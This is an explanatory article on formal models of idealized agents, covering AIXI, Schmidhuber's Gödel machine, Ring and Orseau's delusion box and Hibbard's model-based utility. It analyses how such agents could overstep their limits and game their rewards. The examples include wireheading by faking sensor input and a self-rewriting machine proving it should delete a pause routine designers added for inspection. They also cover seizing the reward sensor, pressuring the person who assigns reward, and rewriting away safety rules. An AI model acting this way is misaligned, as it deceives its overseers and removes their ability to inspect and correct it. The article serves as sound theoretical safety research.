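# Formal models of self-rewriting and knowledge-seeking agents and their safety properties

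## The idealized agents: AIXI and its assumptions

Formal models of self-rewriting and knowledge-seeking agents are mathematical descriptions of artificial agents that can change their own code, tamper with their own sensors, cease to exist, or pursue knowledge instead of reward. In this literature, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. Since about 2000, a small group of theorists has defined such agents precisely enough to prove how they would behave, though usually in ways that make them impossible to run. The proofs matter for safety because these agents don't lack intelligence, so any failure must have another source, such as the goal the designers chose or the agent's place in the world.

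Most of the models start from AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. In his lecture course *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter presents it as a combination of sequential decision theory and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s. Decision theory specifies how an agent should act when it knows the probability of each outcome, and Solomonoff's theory provides those probabilities when the agent doesn't know them. Hutter deliberately ignores how much computation this takes because he first wants a mathematical definition of general intelligence. He remarks that the problem is hard even with this simplification.

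### Actions, observations and programs

At each time step, the agent takes an action from a finite set and the environment returns an observation. In reinforcement learning, the observation includes a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot that acts by moving its motors and sending packets over a network, observes through cameras, and receives its reward from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether it has reached a goal. The history is the full sequence of actions and observations so far, and a policy is a rule that maps every possible history to an action.

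Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant, so the agent can forget most of its history, and often assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake. AIXI's theory makes neither assumption. The agent may be unable to observe parts of the environment, and the environment may change its behaviour after a million steps or contain traps the agent cannot escape.

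The theory assumes that the environment is a computer program that reads the agent's actions and prints observations. A program is consistent with a history if, given the history's actions, it prints exactly the history's observations. Leike considers computability a weak assumption because current quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable theories, and a physical system of finite volume and energy holds only a finite amount of information.

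### The universal prior

Infinitely many programs fit any finite history but make different predictions about what comes next, so the agent needs a weight for each program before it has seen anything. The universal prior gives a program q the weight 2^−|q|, where |q| is the program's length in bits. Hutter builds it by keeping every theory that fits the evidence (Epicurus), preferring simple ones (Occam), measuring simplicity by program length on a universal Turing machine (one that can run any program), and updating by Bayes' rule. The weight of q is also the chance that fair coin flips, fed into the machine as a program, spell out q. For a ten-bit program this chance is 1 in 1,024, and each extra bit halves it.

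A small example shows how the updating works. An agent can press a button or leave it alone, and it sees a lamp that is on or off. Suppose only three environments are possible.

| Environment | Program length | Belief at the start | After pressing and seeing the lamp on | After then waiting and seeing it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: the lamp is always on | 3 bits | 0.615 | 0.640 | 0 |
| Wired: the lamp is on exactly when the agent presses | 4 bits | 0.308 | 0.320 | 0.941 |
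| Coin: the lamp is on or off at random | 6 bits | 0.077 | 0.040 | 0.059 |

The raw weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/64, and dividing each by their sum gives the agent's initial beliefs. After each observation, the agent multiplies an environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to what happened, then divides by the probability the whole mixture gave (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017, *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*). When the agent presses and the lamp is on, Steady and Wired had each given this outcome probability 1, Coin had given it 1/2, and the mixture 0.96, so Coin loses about half its weight. Then the agent waits and the lamp goes off, which permanently reduces Steady's weight to zero.

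What an agent learns depends on what it does. However often this agent presses, the weights of Steady and Wired stay at two to one, so it can tell them apart only by waiting.

### The value recursion

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau write the agent's decision rule in three lines, where h is the history, ha is the history followed by action a, and hao is ha followed by observation o.

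chosen action = the a with the highest vₜ(ha)

vₜ(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · vₜ(hao)

vₜ(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + maxₐ vₜ(ha)

The probability ρ(o | ha) is the mixture's prediction, like the 0.96 for the lamp. The utility function u assigns a number to each history, and the horizon function w(t, k) sets how much weight an agent deciding at time t gives to utility at time k. The agent picks the best action in the top line, averages over everything it might observe next in the middle line, and adds the current weighted utility to the value of the best next action in the bottom line. The last two lines are defined in terms of each other, so the calculation expands into a tree of possible futures that ends only where w drops to zero.

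In the lamp example, let utility be 1 if the lamp is on and the agent did not press the button, 0.8 if it is on and the agent did press (pressing takes a little effort), and 0 if it is off. Looking one step ahead from the start, the agent values pressing at 0.77 and waiting at 0.65, so it presses. Looking two steps ahead, it values pressing at 1.542 and waiting at 1.550, so it waits. Waiting reveals whether the lamp needs the button at all, and if it does not, the agent saves itself the effort on the next step. Looking three steps ahead, it values waiting at 2.45 and pressing at 2.32. The agent has no built-in curiosity, and it seeks information only because it has time left to use it.

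Ring and Orseau define four agents by changing only the utility u and the weights w in the recursion. Their reinforcement-learning agent uses the reward as its utility and gives it full weight over a window of m steps; with the universal prior as ρ, this agent is AIXI. The goal-seeking agent receives utility 1 when it reaches its goal, which can happen only once, and its weights halve with every step of delay, so it favours reaching the goal early. The prediction-seeking agent receives utility 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next observation. The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is −ρ(h), the negative of the total weight of the programs that still fit the history, and is counted only at a single moment m steps ahead. This agent does well by ruling out as much of that weight as it can. All four agents reason in the same way, so any difference in their behaviour in the same environment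 must come from u or w.

With the horizon function, the agent may drop a plan without having learned anything new. If its window covers the next 20 steps, a reward due at step 100 has no weight at step 50 but full weight at step 90. Leike avoids this by giving each time step a fixed weight, whatever step the agent has reached. The usual choice is geometric discounting, which gives step k a weight of γ^k. With γ = 0.99, 99 per cent of the remaining weight falls within the next 459 steps.

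### Programs that stop printing

Some programs print a few observations, then run forever without printing another. We can add one such program, Dud, to the lamp example. Dud is four bits long, turns the lamp on once and never prints again. After the first step the agent assigns 24 per cent of its belief to Dud, and the probabilities of "on" and "off" at the second step add up to only 0.76.

An assignment with this kind of leak is a semimeasure. In Leike's definition, a semimeasure ν gives the empty string a value of at most 1, and gives every string x a value at least as large as the sum of the values of its one-symbol continuations. If both hold with equality, ν is an ordinary probability measure. Solomonoff's repair rescales the probabilities of the possible next symbols so that they sum to 1, keeping their ratios. Another repair would be to exclude the programs that stop producing output,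 but no algorithm can identify them all, and Leike proves that the resulting predictor is further from computable than the leaky one. Some theorists keep the leak and interpret the missing probability as the agent's probability of dying.

### What AIXI achieves, and under which prior

AIXI is by construction the best policy on average, judged by its own prior. This guarantee is weaker than it seems because the prior depends on program length, which in turn depends on the choice of universal machine. The choice hardly matters for pure prediction, since using a different machine changes the number of errors on a computable sequence by at most a constant. No such bound holds for action, as Leike shows by constructing the dogmatic prior.

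The choice of prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy, such as "press forever". One construction pairs every environment with a twin that behaves identically while the agent obeys the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first disobedience. It then assigns the twins nearly all the prior weight, a share of 1 − ε. As long as the agent obeys, no observation can distinguish a twin from its original, so the twins keep their share of the weight. Disobedience therefore has an expected value of at most ε, and AIXI keeps pressing as long as the expected value of pressing is higher than that. The prior is contrived, but it still gives every program some weight, which is all the general theory requires. A claim about what AIXI would do is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prior.

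Asymptotic optimality is a standard defined without reference to the prior. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap between its value and that of the best policy converges to zero over time with probability 1. The weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time. Leike argues that asymptotic optimality is the only known standard for general environments that is both demanding and objective. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, because it stops exploring too soon.

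This failure affects some of Ring and Orseau's arguments, which concern an agent that already knows the true environment. They expect the learning agent to converge to the same behaviour, but for AIXI this does not hold in every computable environment, by a proof that Leike credits to Orseau. It may still hold in a particular environment, but that would need a separate argument.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, recall that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can guarantee to end up within ε of the best value in the strong sense when ε is below 1/4. They then construct an agent that can do so for any ε above zero. It predicts the returns of its own actions directly, without a model of the environment, and occasionally takes a random action. The proof requires the agent's hypotheses to include the truth about its own future returns. Even the strong standard guarantees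 little, however. It compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current situation, so an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal, and it places no limit on what happens in the first thousand or billion steps.

### Why prove theorems about agents nobody can build

No program can compute AIXI, because working out what every other program will print would require solving the halting problem. A quantity is limit computable if some program can print successive guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, even though nobody can tell when they have settled. Leike showed that AIXI as normally defined is not even limit computable, because it has to detect exact ties between actions. An agent that only has to come within ε of the best value is limit computable.

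Aslanides and colleagues present these agents as models of rational behaviour, not as practical algorithms. Ring and Orseau argue that they are still worth studying because only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, and this guarantee helps in thinking about the limits of computable agents. The theorems are most useful for testing general claims about what any sufficiently intelligent agent would do. If an agent with unlimited computation and faultless updating still takes control of its own reward signal, that counterexample refutes the claim that enough intelligence prevents such behaviour. The theorems give weaker support to forecasts about real systems, which only approximate the ideal and may depart from it at a step on which a proof depends. Kim and Lee note that, unlike AIXI, most practical reinforcement learning does not use an explicit model of the environment.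 Such a theorem therefore supports a conditional conclusion about how an agent will behave if it really maximizes a given utility, under a given prior, in a given class of environments.

### The agent outside its environment

Everything so far assumes that the agent is outside the world it acts on and interacts with it only through actions and observations. Leike calls this the dualistic model and considers it accurate for a program that plays chess or Go. It is false for a robot, because the robot's processor is physically part of its environment.

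The assumption is built into the recursion. No action available to the agent alters u, w or ρ. The maximum in the last line presupposes that at every future step the agent will still exist and be able to choose, with the same utility function and unlimited time to think. The environment can withhold reward forever, but it cannot switch the agent off or edit it. If the agent's cameras show it a computer, nothing in the three lines identifies that computer as the one running them.

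Ring and Orseau call the assumption strong and unrealistic. They relax it by first giving the agent control over its own inputs, then letting the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. Others have since tried to move the agent's whole computation inside the environment, but in 2016 Leike still called decision-making in that setting underdeveloped.

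## The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after a proof, 2003–2009

AIXI cannot change its own decision rule. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program, the Gödel machine, that can rewrite any part of its code, including the part that decides on rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, named the machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to their own provability. Unlike AIXI, the machine would run on an ordinary computer. Its proof requirement is a gate, meaning a procedure that accepts or rejects proposed self-modifications.

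### Hutter's fixed proof searcher

Hutter had already used proof search in two computable algorithms. One of them, HSEARCH, solves well-defined problems such as factoring a number. It searches all proofs in order of length for programs that provably solve every instance of the problem within a known time. Meanwhile, it spends most of its time running whichever of these programs has the best time bound so far. HSEARCH is nearly as fast as the fastest program that provably solves the problem, apart from a delay that is the same for every instance.

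Hutter's other algorithm, AIXI(t,l), is a version of AIXI with limits on computation. Before it acts, it examines every proof up to length L to find programs that provably never overestimate their own future reward. It keeps those that are at most l bits long and run for at most t steps per cycle. In each cycle it runs all the programs it kept and follows the one that predicts the most reward. Examining the proofs takes on the order of L·2^L steps, and each later cycle takes t·2^l. Setting l to 100 bits, enough for about a dozen characters of text, allows more than 10^30 programs.

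Theorists usually omit such constants from their results because they do not grow with the problem. Schmidhuber estimates that they typically exceed 10^1000, and objects that Hutter's algorithms can never reduce them because the algorithms' proof searchers are fixed. HSEARCH also has to prove that a program works for every instance, even when the user cares about only one. The Gödel machine can rewrite its own proof searcher, and it has to prove only what matters for its utility.

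### The machine's memory and its goal

The machine's whole state at time t is a string of bits, s(t), parts of which have names. At each step, the hardware uses a fixed rule to compute the next state from the current state and the state of the environment.

| Part of the state | Contents | Can an accepted rewrite change it? |
|---|---|---|
| time | The step counter, which the hardware advances | No |
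| x | The latest input from the environment | No |
| y | The output to the environment | Yes |
| p | The software: the problem solver, the proof searcher and the axioms | Yes |
| proof | The proof under construction | Yes |
| switchprog | The candidate rewrite, which is itself a program | Yes |
| switchbit | 0 until the machine accepts a candidate, then 1 | Yes |

The initial problem solver can be any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, or even AIXI(t,l). It acts in the environment while the proof searcher runs alongside it. The usual goal is to maximize expected reward over the rest of the machine's life:

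u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(time) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here r is the reward at each step, T is the machine's last step, and μ is a probability distribution over the environment's responses. μ may be unknown to the machine, but it belongs to a known set of distributions. Designers can replace this formula with another, such as worst-case reward.

This utility depends on the state s, which includes the machine's own software. Two versions of the code can therefore have different utilities in the same situation, which AIXI's value recursion cannot express. The clock also keeps running while the machine computes, so slow reasoning reduces its reward.

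### The axioms

To prove anything about itself, the machine needs a description of itself in a formal language. The initial software contains six groups of axioms:

- Hardware axioms specify how each instruction changes the state. One might state that the pointer to the current instruction advances by one unless the program jumps elsewhere.
- Reward axioms assign values to inputs and costs to computations and outputs. In Schmidhuber's example, total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
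- Environment axioms restrict how the environment can respond. They may assume only that it is computable, or they may describe it completely.
- Uncertainty and string axioms supply ordinary arithmetic, probability theory and rules for manipulating strings.
- Initial-state axioms list the bits of the starting state, including the software.
- Utility axioms define u.

The initial-state axioms describe the software that contains them. The technique that lets a program print its own source code resolves this apparent circularity. As Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) explain in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a finite program cannot contain a literal copy of all of itself as one of its parts. It can, however, store a description of its main body, together with code that expands the description into the full text.

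### How the machine builds a proof

The searcher tests proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. A short technique can generate a very long proof, so searching through techniques can be much quicker than searching through proofs. A technique can read any part of the state, but it can build a proof and propose a rewrite only through six instructions:

- get-axiom adds an axiom to the proof.
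- apply-rule applies a rule of inference to two earlier theorems and adds the result.
- delete-theorem removes a theorem to free memory.
- set-switchprog copies part of the technique's scratch memory into switchprog, as the candidate rewrite.
- state2theorem reads some bits of the current state and adds the reading to the proof, with the time at which it was true.
- check tests whether the last theorem justifies the candidate and, if it does, runs the candidate.

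None of these instructions can add an invalid step, so a finished proof needs no separate verification. The unusual one, state2theorem, turns an observation into a theorem. This lets the machine reason from what the environment has sent, or run a program and use the result instead of deriving it. Some bits change while the machine is reading them, so the instruction first checks that the reading will be stable.

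The searcher gives each technique w a probability P(w), with shorter techniques more probable, and works in phases. In phase i it runs every technique whose probability is at least 2^−i, for up to 2^i·P(w) steps each. A technique with probability 1/1,024 gets one step in phase 10 and 1,024 steps in phase 20. If some technique w can find a proof in f steps, the whole search takes at most a fixed multiple of f/P(w) steps. The factor 1/P(w) does not grow with the difficulty of the theorem, so the search has the best possible order of growth.

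That factor can still be enormous. A technique made of 20 instructions, each from a set of ten, has a probability of 10^−20. At a billion steps per second, the search could take more than 3,000 years to run the technique's first step. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can rewrite the searcher, but the original searcher must first find the proof that justifies doing so. The original constant therefore slows at least that first search.

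### The target theorem

The check instruction looks for a theorem of one particular form:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The two states differ in only one bit. If the bit is 1, the machine runs the candidate rewrite. If it is 0, the solver keeps acting and the searcher keeps searching. The theorem therefore means that switching at t₁ has a higher expected utility than continuing to search.

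The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. Once the machine has proved a target theorem, the check instruction tests whether there is still time to set the bit before t₁. If so, it sets the bit, waits until t₁ has passed and transfers control to switchprog. No other instruction can set the bit or start the candidate.

A proof only has to show which utility is higher, not calculate either one. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the candidate rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. If making the change takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, it may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile without knowing how much reward it will bring.

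### A worked comparison

Suppose the machine has 8,000 steps left. Its current solver earns one unit of reward every 100 steps, so it would collect 80 units by the end. A candidate rewrite that earns one unit every 50 steps would collect 160.

To prove the target theorem, the machine needs more than a proof that 160 is greater than 80. If it declines the candidate, its searcher keeps running and may find another rewrite, so the machine has to prove that switching beats whatever this search would lead to. The table compares three possible futures, assuming that rewrites take no time and that searching does not slow the solver.

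| What the searcher would find next | Continue searching | Switch and delete the searcher | Switch and keep the searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 80 | 160 | 160 |
| The same candidate again, 1,000 steps later | 10 + 140 = 150 | 160 | 160 |
| A rewrite that earns one unit every 10 steps, 2,000 steps later | 20 + 600 = 620 | 160 | 40 + 600 = 640 |

The case in the second row is quite likely, because the search runs the same techniques again in later phases. Declining the candidate would then only postpone it and lose 10 units. In the third row, a candidate that deletes the searcher does far worse than waiting, but one that keeps the searcher still does 20 units better.

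The machine must rule out futures like the one in the third row before it accepts a candidate that deletes the searcher. It might do this by deriving an upper limit on reward from its axioms. For example, if the environment never gives more than one unit per 50 steps, no later discovery can make waiting worth 160. Without such a limit, the machine would have to prove that the searcher won't find a rewrite this good in the next 7,100 steps or so, after which the rewrite would come too late to matter. That requires predicting the results of the search before it finishes.

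A candidate that keeps the searcher avoids this problem, since the machine only needs to prove that later discoveries will be about as valuable after the switch as they would have been without it, and can do so without knowing what the searcher will find. But those discoveries will concern a machine with different code, and the proof may have to rely on later proofs being correct. Löb's theorem makes this difficult for any consistent proof system.

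### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber generalizes from this comparison in his Global Optimality Theorem. If the axioms are consistent, then for any utility function that can be written formally, running a rewrite after the machine proves a target theorem has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

The proof takes only a few lines. At t₁ the machine can either run the candidate or keep searching. The second option includes every rewrite the searcher could produce later, possibly infinitely many, and the delay before each one. If any of them made waiting better, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it. A program that simply accepted every improvement over its current version might settle for a small gain and lose access to a larger one. The Gödel machine avoids this because the value of its current version already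 includes the larger gain.

The argument needs a stronger assumption than consistency, because axioms that lead to no contradiction can still be false. Suppose a reward axiom gives a lever a value of 3 when it really pays 1. The machine could correctly derive a target theorem for a rewrite that makes it press this lever, and then earn less than before. The argument holds if the axioms are true of the hardware, the software and the environment. Zhang and colleagues also rely on consistency when they extend the result to their own self-modifying program, which they prove equivalent to a Gödel machine.

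Real hardware also makes errors, so an axiom that describes it as perfectly reliable is false. Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic machine should prove statements that hold with a certain probability. Each rewrite it accepts would then only probably be an improvement.

In the theorem, "globally optimal" means optimal relative to what this particular searcher would find in the time available, not relative to every possible program. In the example, a program might exist that earns one unit at every step, for a total of 8,000. If the searcher would not find a proof about it in time, the rewrite worth 160 can still count as globally optimal. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite it can accept.

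More worryingly, the new code might damage itself once it is in control. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, replies that the utility of switching already accounts for this. It includes everything that happens afterwards, including all later rewrites by the new code, so it would be lower if those rewrites would ruin the machine. One proof therefore covers the rewrite, any change it makes to the method of rewriting, and any further change to that method. In a later lecture, Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, he calls this the main point of the self-referential design.

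This reply is correct if the machine can prove the target theorem, but the proof is harder to find because it has to cover the new code's whole future. The proof also protects only expected utility, so the machine will accept a rewrite with a small chance of disaster if the probable gains are large enough.

### Rewriting the searcher, the axioms and the utility function

The machine applies the same test to every part of its software. A modest rewrite might change how the machine divides its time between the solver and the searcher. Another might make the solver run experiments, if the expected value of the knowledge is greater than that of the resources needed to get it. The machine can also decide to build itself better hardware. In Schmidhuber's example, a machine with 100 years to live might prove that it should spend ten of them building faster computers.

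Limited rewrites are often easier to prove useful than complete ones. Schmidhuber imagines an agent whose fridge is empty at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that leaving immediately is better than staying hungry. It can then change its plan for the evening and leave the other details for later. For this example he uses a relaxed target theorem with ≥ in place of >, so the machine accepts any rewrite that provably does not lower its utility. Under the relaxed rule, the machine may also change anything that its utility function does not depend on.

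The machine may also replace its proof searcher. Schmidhuber expects it to speed up parts of the searcher or change the order in which it tries techniques, but usually to keep looking for proofs. However, in an environment that gives the most reward for repeating a single action as quickly as possible, the machine may delete the searcher and most of its other software. This matters for safety because the deletion is hard to undo, although Schmidhuber calls such environments uninteresting. If the axioms were wrong about the reward, the machine has removed the software it could have used to justify another change.

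The rule for axioms is similar. The machine might add theorems it has already derived as axioms, to avoid proving them again. Schmidhuber specifies that it must first prove, from the old axioms, that the change is useful.

The utility function is the most important case. The machine judges any change to this function by the function it has now, so it would not adopt a new one that awards a million units for doing nothing. A version of itself that did nothing would earn no reward under the present function, compared with at least 80 in the example, so the machine has no proof that the switch is useful. It could adopt a new function that leads to the same choices with less computation, or change its goal in an environment that rewards it for doing so. Goal change comes up again for AIXI-style agents, which choose by expected utility without requiring a proof.

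### Orseau's two objections

Laurent Orseau developed the agent models in the previous section with Ring. In a 2013 interview with Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, he called the Gödel machine a very nice design but had two complaints about it.

His first complaint was that the machine is not formalized well enough to say whether and how it works. This seems fair. Schmidhuber describes and illustrates the groups of axioms, but he does not give a complete set for any machine or write out the proof of any target theorem. He argues that simple cases are easy to construct. For instance, the initial solver might be AIXI(t,l) in an environment that rewards pressing a lever. AIXI(t,l) earns nothing during its long preparation, so a simple set of axioms should allow a short proof that the machine ought to stop preparing and start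 pressing. That is plausible, but he provides neither the axioms nor the proof.

Orseau also objected to the amount of computation needed to search for proofs. He compared the machine with Levin search, a method that tries out programs until one produces the desired output. Running each program is quick, but the number of programs grows exponentially with their length. In his view, the Gödel machine also searches for a proof of each proposition it considers, which increases the computation, very roughly, from exponential to double-exponential. Levin search is already hardly practical, and proving that an improvement will come at some unknown future step is harder still.

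Orseau's double-exponential estimate does not quite match Schmidhuber's searcher, in which a single technique produces both the candidate rewrite and its proof, so the machine does not run a separate search for every candidate. The computation required grows exponentially with the length of the technique. But even a short rewrite may need a long, complicated proof, and therefore a long technique, so Orseau's practical conclusion holds even if his estimate is too high. In 2006, Schmidhuber acknowledged in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that no practical implementation existed yet, and that one would probably need a careful choice of axioms and initial searcher.

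Orseau suggested limiting the machine to simpler kinds of proof. It could, for example, use a model of the world to simulate each option for a fixed number of steps. Such proofs would be easy to check, and the procedure would always finish. But Orseau also pointed out that the result starts to look a lot like an approximation of AIXI.

### Improvements that the machine cannot prove

The Gödel machine gives up completeness by ignoring any improvement it cannot prove, so it will never make some useful rewrites. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the theorem needed to justify a rewrite may be one of them. Zhang and colleagues reach a related conclusion from Rice's theorem. No procedure that always gives an answer can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program meets a given standard of performance.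 A test that always gives an answer must therefore accept some programs that fall short or reject some that do not.

Schmidhuber plays down this problem, arguing that if no proof shows that a rewrite is useful, humans cannot do much about it either. He adds that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life will encounter only a limited number of events.

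The point about a limited life is a good reply to the logical objection. If the machine's axioms completely described finite hardware and a finite environment, it could in principle compare the two options by simulating both until the end. But the simulation could take longer than the machine has left, so a provable rewrite may be useless because the proof comes too late.

The comparison with humans is less convincing, because people often adopt improvements without a proof. They try something, measure the result, and go back if it fails. Schmidhuber had built learning systems that worked this way. His success-story algorithm let a program modify itself and later undid any modifications that had not been followed by a lasting increase in the rate of reward. This method can keep a bad change that coincided with good luck, but it can also benefit from changes that a Gödel machine would have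 to ignore for lack of a proof. This is why later designs for self-improving programs mostly rely on tests.

### Safety and the choice of utility function

The proof requirement applies only to rewrites, so the initial solver can act in the environment from the first step without proving anything. A dangerous solver stays dangerous until the machine finds a rewrite that is both safer and provably better by the utility function, which may never happen.

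The proof requirement also does not protect safety measures that the designers write into the code but leave out of the utility function. Suppose they add a routine that pauses the machine for 1,000 of its remaining 8,000 steps so that they can inspect it. A solver that earns one unit of utility every 50 steps loses 20 units to the pause. If the utility function gives no value to inspection, and the axioms do not predict that the inspectors will do anything useful, then deleting the routine is an improvement, and the machine may well be able to prove it.

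Zhang and colleagues conclude that any program that can rewrite all of its own code can also rewrite the part that enforces a safety rule, so unconditional protection has to come from outside the program, for example from hardware it cannot alter. They prove that some sequence of rewrites could remove the rule, but whether a particular machine would make those rewrites depends on its utility function and on what it can prove.

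No rewrite can alter the Gödel machine's clock or its input x, so the machine can't write a better reward directly into its input. But its outputs affect the environment, which supplies that input. The machine could therefore take control of the sensor that measures its performance, or put pressure on the person who decides its reward. If it proves that a rewrite for this purpose will bring in more reward than continuing to search, it will accept the rewrite, which is optimal under the Global Optimality Theorem.

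## The delusion box and the agents that would use it, 2011–2022

Agents other than the Gödel machine might also take control of their own sensors. In 2011, Ring and Orseau added this possibility to the AIXI framework and worked out which agents would do it.

Ring and Orseau start from a familiar problem in robotics. A robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles soon learns to drive in circles, which satisfies the rule without exploring anything. Ring and Orseau expect a more intelligent agent to achieve high utility more directly, by changing the information that reaches its sensors.

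### How the box works

The environment has two parts. The inner environment contains everything the designers care about, and the delusion box sits between it and the agent. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a program d to the box. The inner environment returns an observation oᵉ, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result:

o = d(oᵉ)

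At the start, the program d passes every observation through unchanged. An agent whose goal is to observe a lit lamp can replace d with a program that reports "on" whether or not the lamp is lit. The inner environment cannot read d, so nothing in it reacts to the deception.

The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts and has to learn this like any other fact. P(DB) is the probability it assigns to the box existing. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to raise P(DB) as high as their arguments need. AIXI may stop exploring before then, so the conclusions apply to agents that already believe the box exists.

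Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", reserving "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, agrees that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. He adds that they don't depend on how the agent calculates probabilities, so they apply well beyond AIXI.

### Three agents that use the box

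The reward agent can program the box to report a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step. Let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P(DB), since the agent gets 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it does not. Leaving it alone is worth at most

P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) · 1

because the agent earns r̄ if there is a box and cannot earn more than 1 if there isn't. The agent will certainly use the box once the lower limit for using it is above the upper limit for leaving it alone:

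P(DB) > 1 − P(DB) · (1 − r̄)

P(DB) · (2 − r̄) > 1

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄)

This is Statement 1. The last column of the table gives the threshold under the less extreme assumption that the agent expects to earn r̄ honestly whether or not a box exists.

| Average honest reward r̄ | Threshold 1/(2 − r̄) | Threshold if honest reward is always r̄ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

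The more reward an agent already receives, the more confident it must be that the box exists before it switches to using it. High reward therefore delays the switch, but prevents it only if r̄ is exactly 1 and the box can't add anything. These thresholds may be too high. If sending a program to a nonexistent box has no effect, the agent loses nothing by trying, and any probability above zero that the box exists is enough.

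Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats neglected food to send current through a wire in their brain's reward centre. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-style agents, includes a demo of wireheading and calls it "almost by definition" the most rational choice for a reward-maximizing agent.

The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal, but it judges from its observations alone whether it has reached its goal, so it can program the box to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success. Its utility halves with every step of delay. If faking success takes f steps and actually achieving it takes n, faking is worth at least P(DB) · 2^−f and achieving it at most 2^−n, so the agent uses the box once P(DB) exceeds 2^(f−n) (Statement 2). If a robot needs 30 steps to climb a hill and one step to fake the view from the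 top, a probability of about one in 537 million is enough. If the climb also takes one step, the box offers no advantage.

Statement 3 concerns the prediction-seeking agent, which gets utility for each observation it predicts correctly. A good predictor makes roughly log₂(1/ρ) errors while learning an environment of prior weight ρ. Suppose all environments with a box have a combined weight of 2^−20, and the true one, with all its detail, has a weight of 2^−1000. The agent then needs about 20 errors to learn that it has a box and about 1,000 to learn how the world works. It can therefore program the box to print the same symbol forever, and so avoid all further errors, long before it understands the world.

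The delusion box affects the three agents differently. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the real environment. The reward agent only needs to overwrite its reward and can leave its other observations intact, so it keeps all its knowledge of the world and its ability to reason. In this model it has no use for either, because the box works whatever happens outside. They become useful once the environment can damage the agent, and Ring and Orseau find that it then behaves like an agent that wants only to survive.

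### Why the knowledge seeker prefers the real world

The knowledge-seeking agent gets utility from ruling out programs that might be its environment. Suppose eight possible environments remain, with equal weights that add up to 1. Each has a delusion box, and each would produce a different series of three bits if the agent left the box alone. Each observation would then rule out half of the remaining environments, leaving a total weight of 1/8 after three steps. If the agent instead programs the box to print 1, 1, 1, all eight environments produce the same observations, so none is ruled out and the total weight stays at 1.

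In his interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau explains the intuition this way. An agent cannot add new knowledge to its environment because it already knows whatever it would add. He suspects, but is not certain, that knowledge-seeking is the only non-trivial utility function an agent cannot satisfy by faking.

According to Statement 4, the optimal knowledge-seeking agent will not "consistently" use the box. This wording allows for uses that destroy no information. In the example, the agent could program the box to swap 0s and 1s and still get down to 1/8, because it could work out the original bits.

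Ring and Orseau's argument is also limited to an agent that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, although the agent's utility still measures how much weight its observations remove from the prior. A learner that has just discovered the box has a good reason to use it, since it doesn't yet know whether the box will run every program correctly. Its interest should fade as the tests succeed, but the argument does not prove this.

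The argument also assumes a deterministic world, because this version of the agent can mistake random noise for knowledge. Orseau accepts that one could call this self-delusion too.

Finally, the agent has to foresee everything its own program will do. An agent with unlimited computation can do this, but a real one could program the box to print the results of a calculation too long to do internally, and the output would surprise it. Whether this counts as delusion depends on what the designers wanted. The agent would learn some mathematics but nothing about the world outside the box.

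Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This goes further than their argument supports, because refusing the delusion box shows that an agent remains interested in the world but does not show that it will act usefully or harmlessly. Hibbard objects that knowledge-seeking is a very specialized goal, while designers need a way to prevent self-delusion in agents that do all kinds of work.

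### Utility defined on a model of the world

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, starts with how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. He bases this on his mental model of the world, and a film of happy dogs would not improve that judgement.

His agents work in the same way. During a training period, the agent looks for the single program that best explains its history, balancing each program's fit against its length. It then searches this learned model for the thing the designers described, such as a particular variable. From then on, its utility depends on the state of that thing in the model. If the model leaves the state uncertain, the agent averages over the possibilities.

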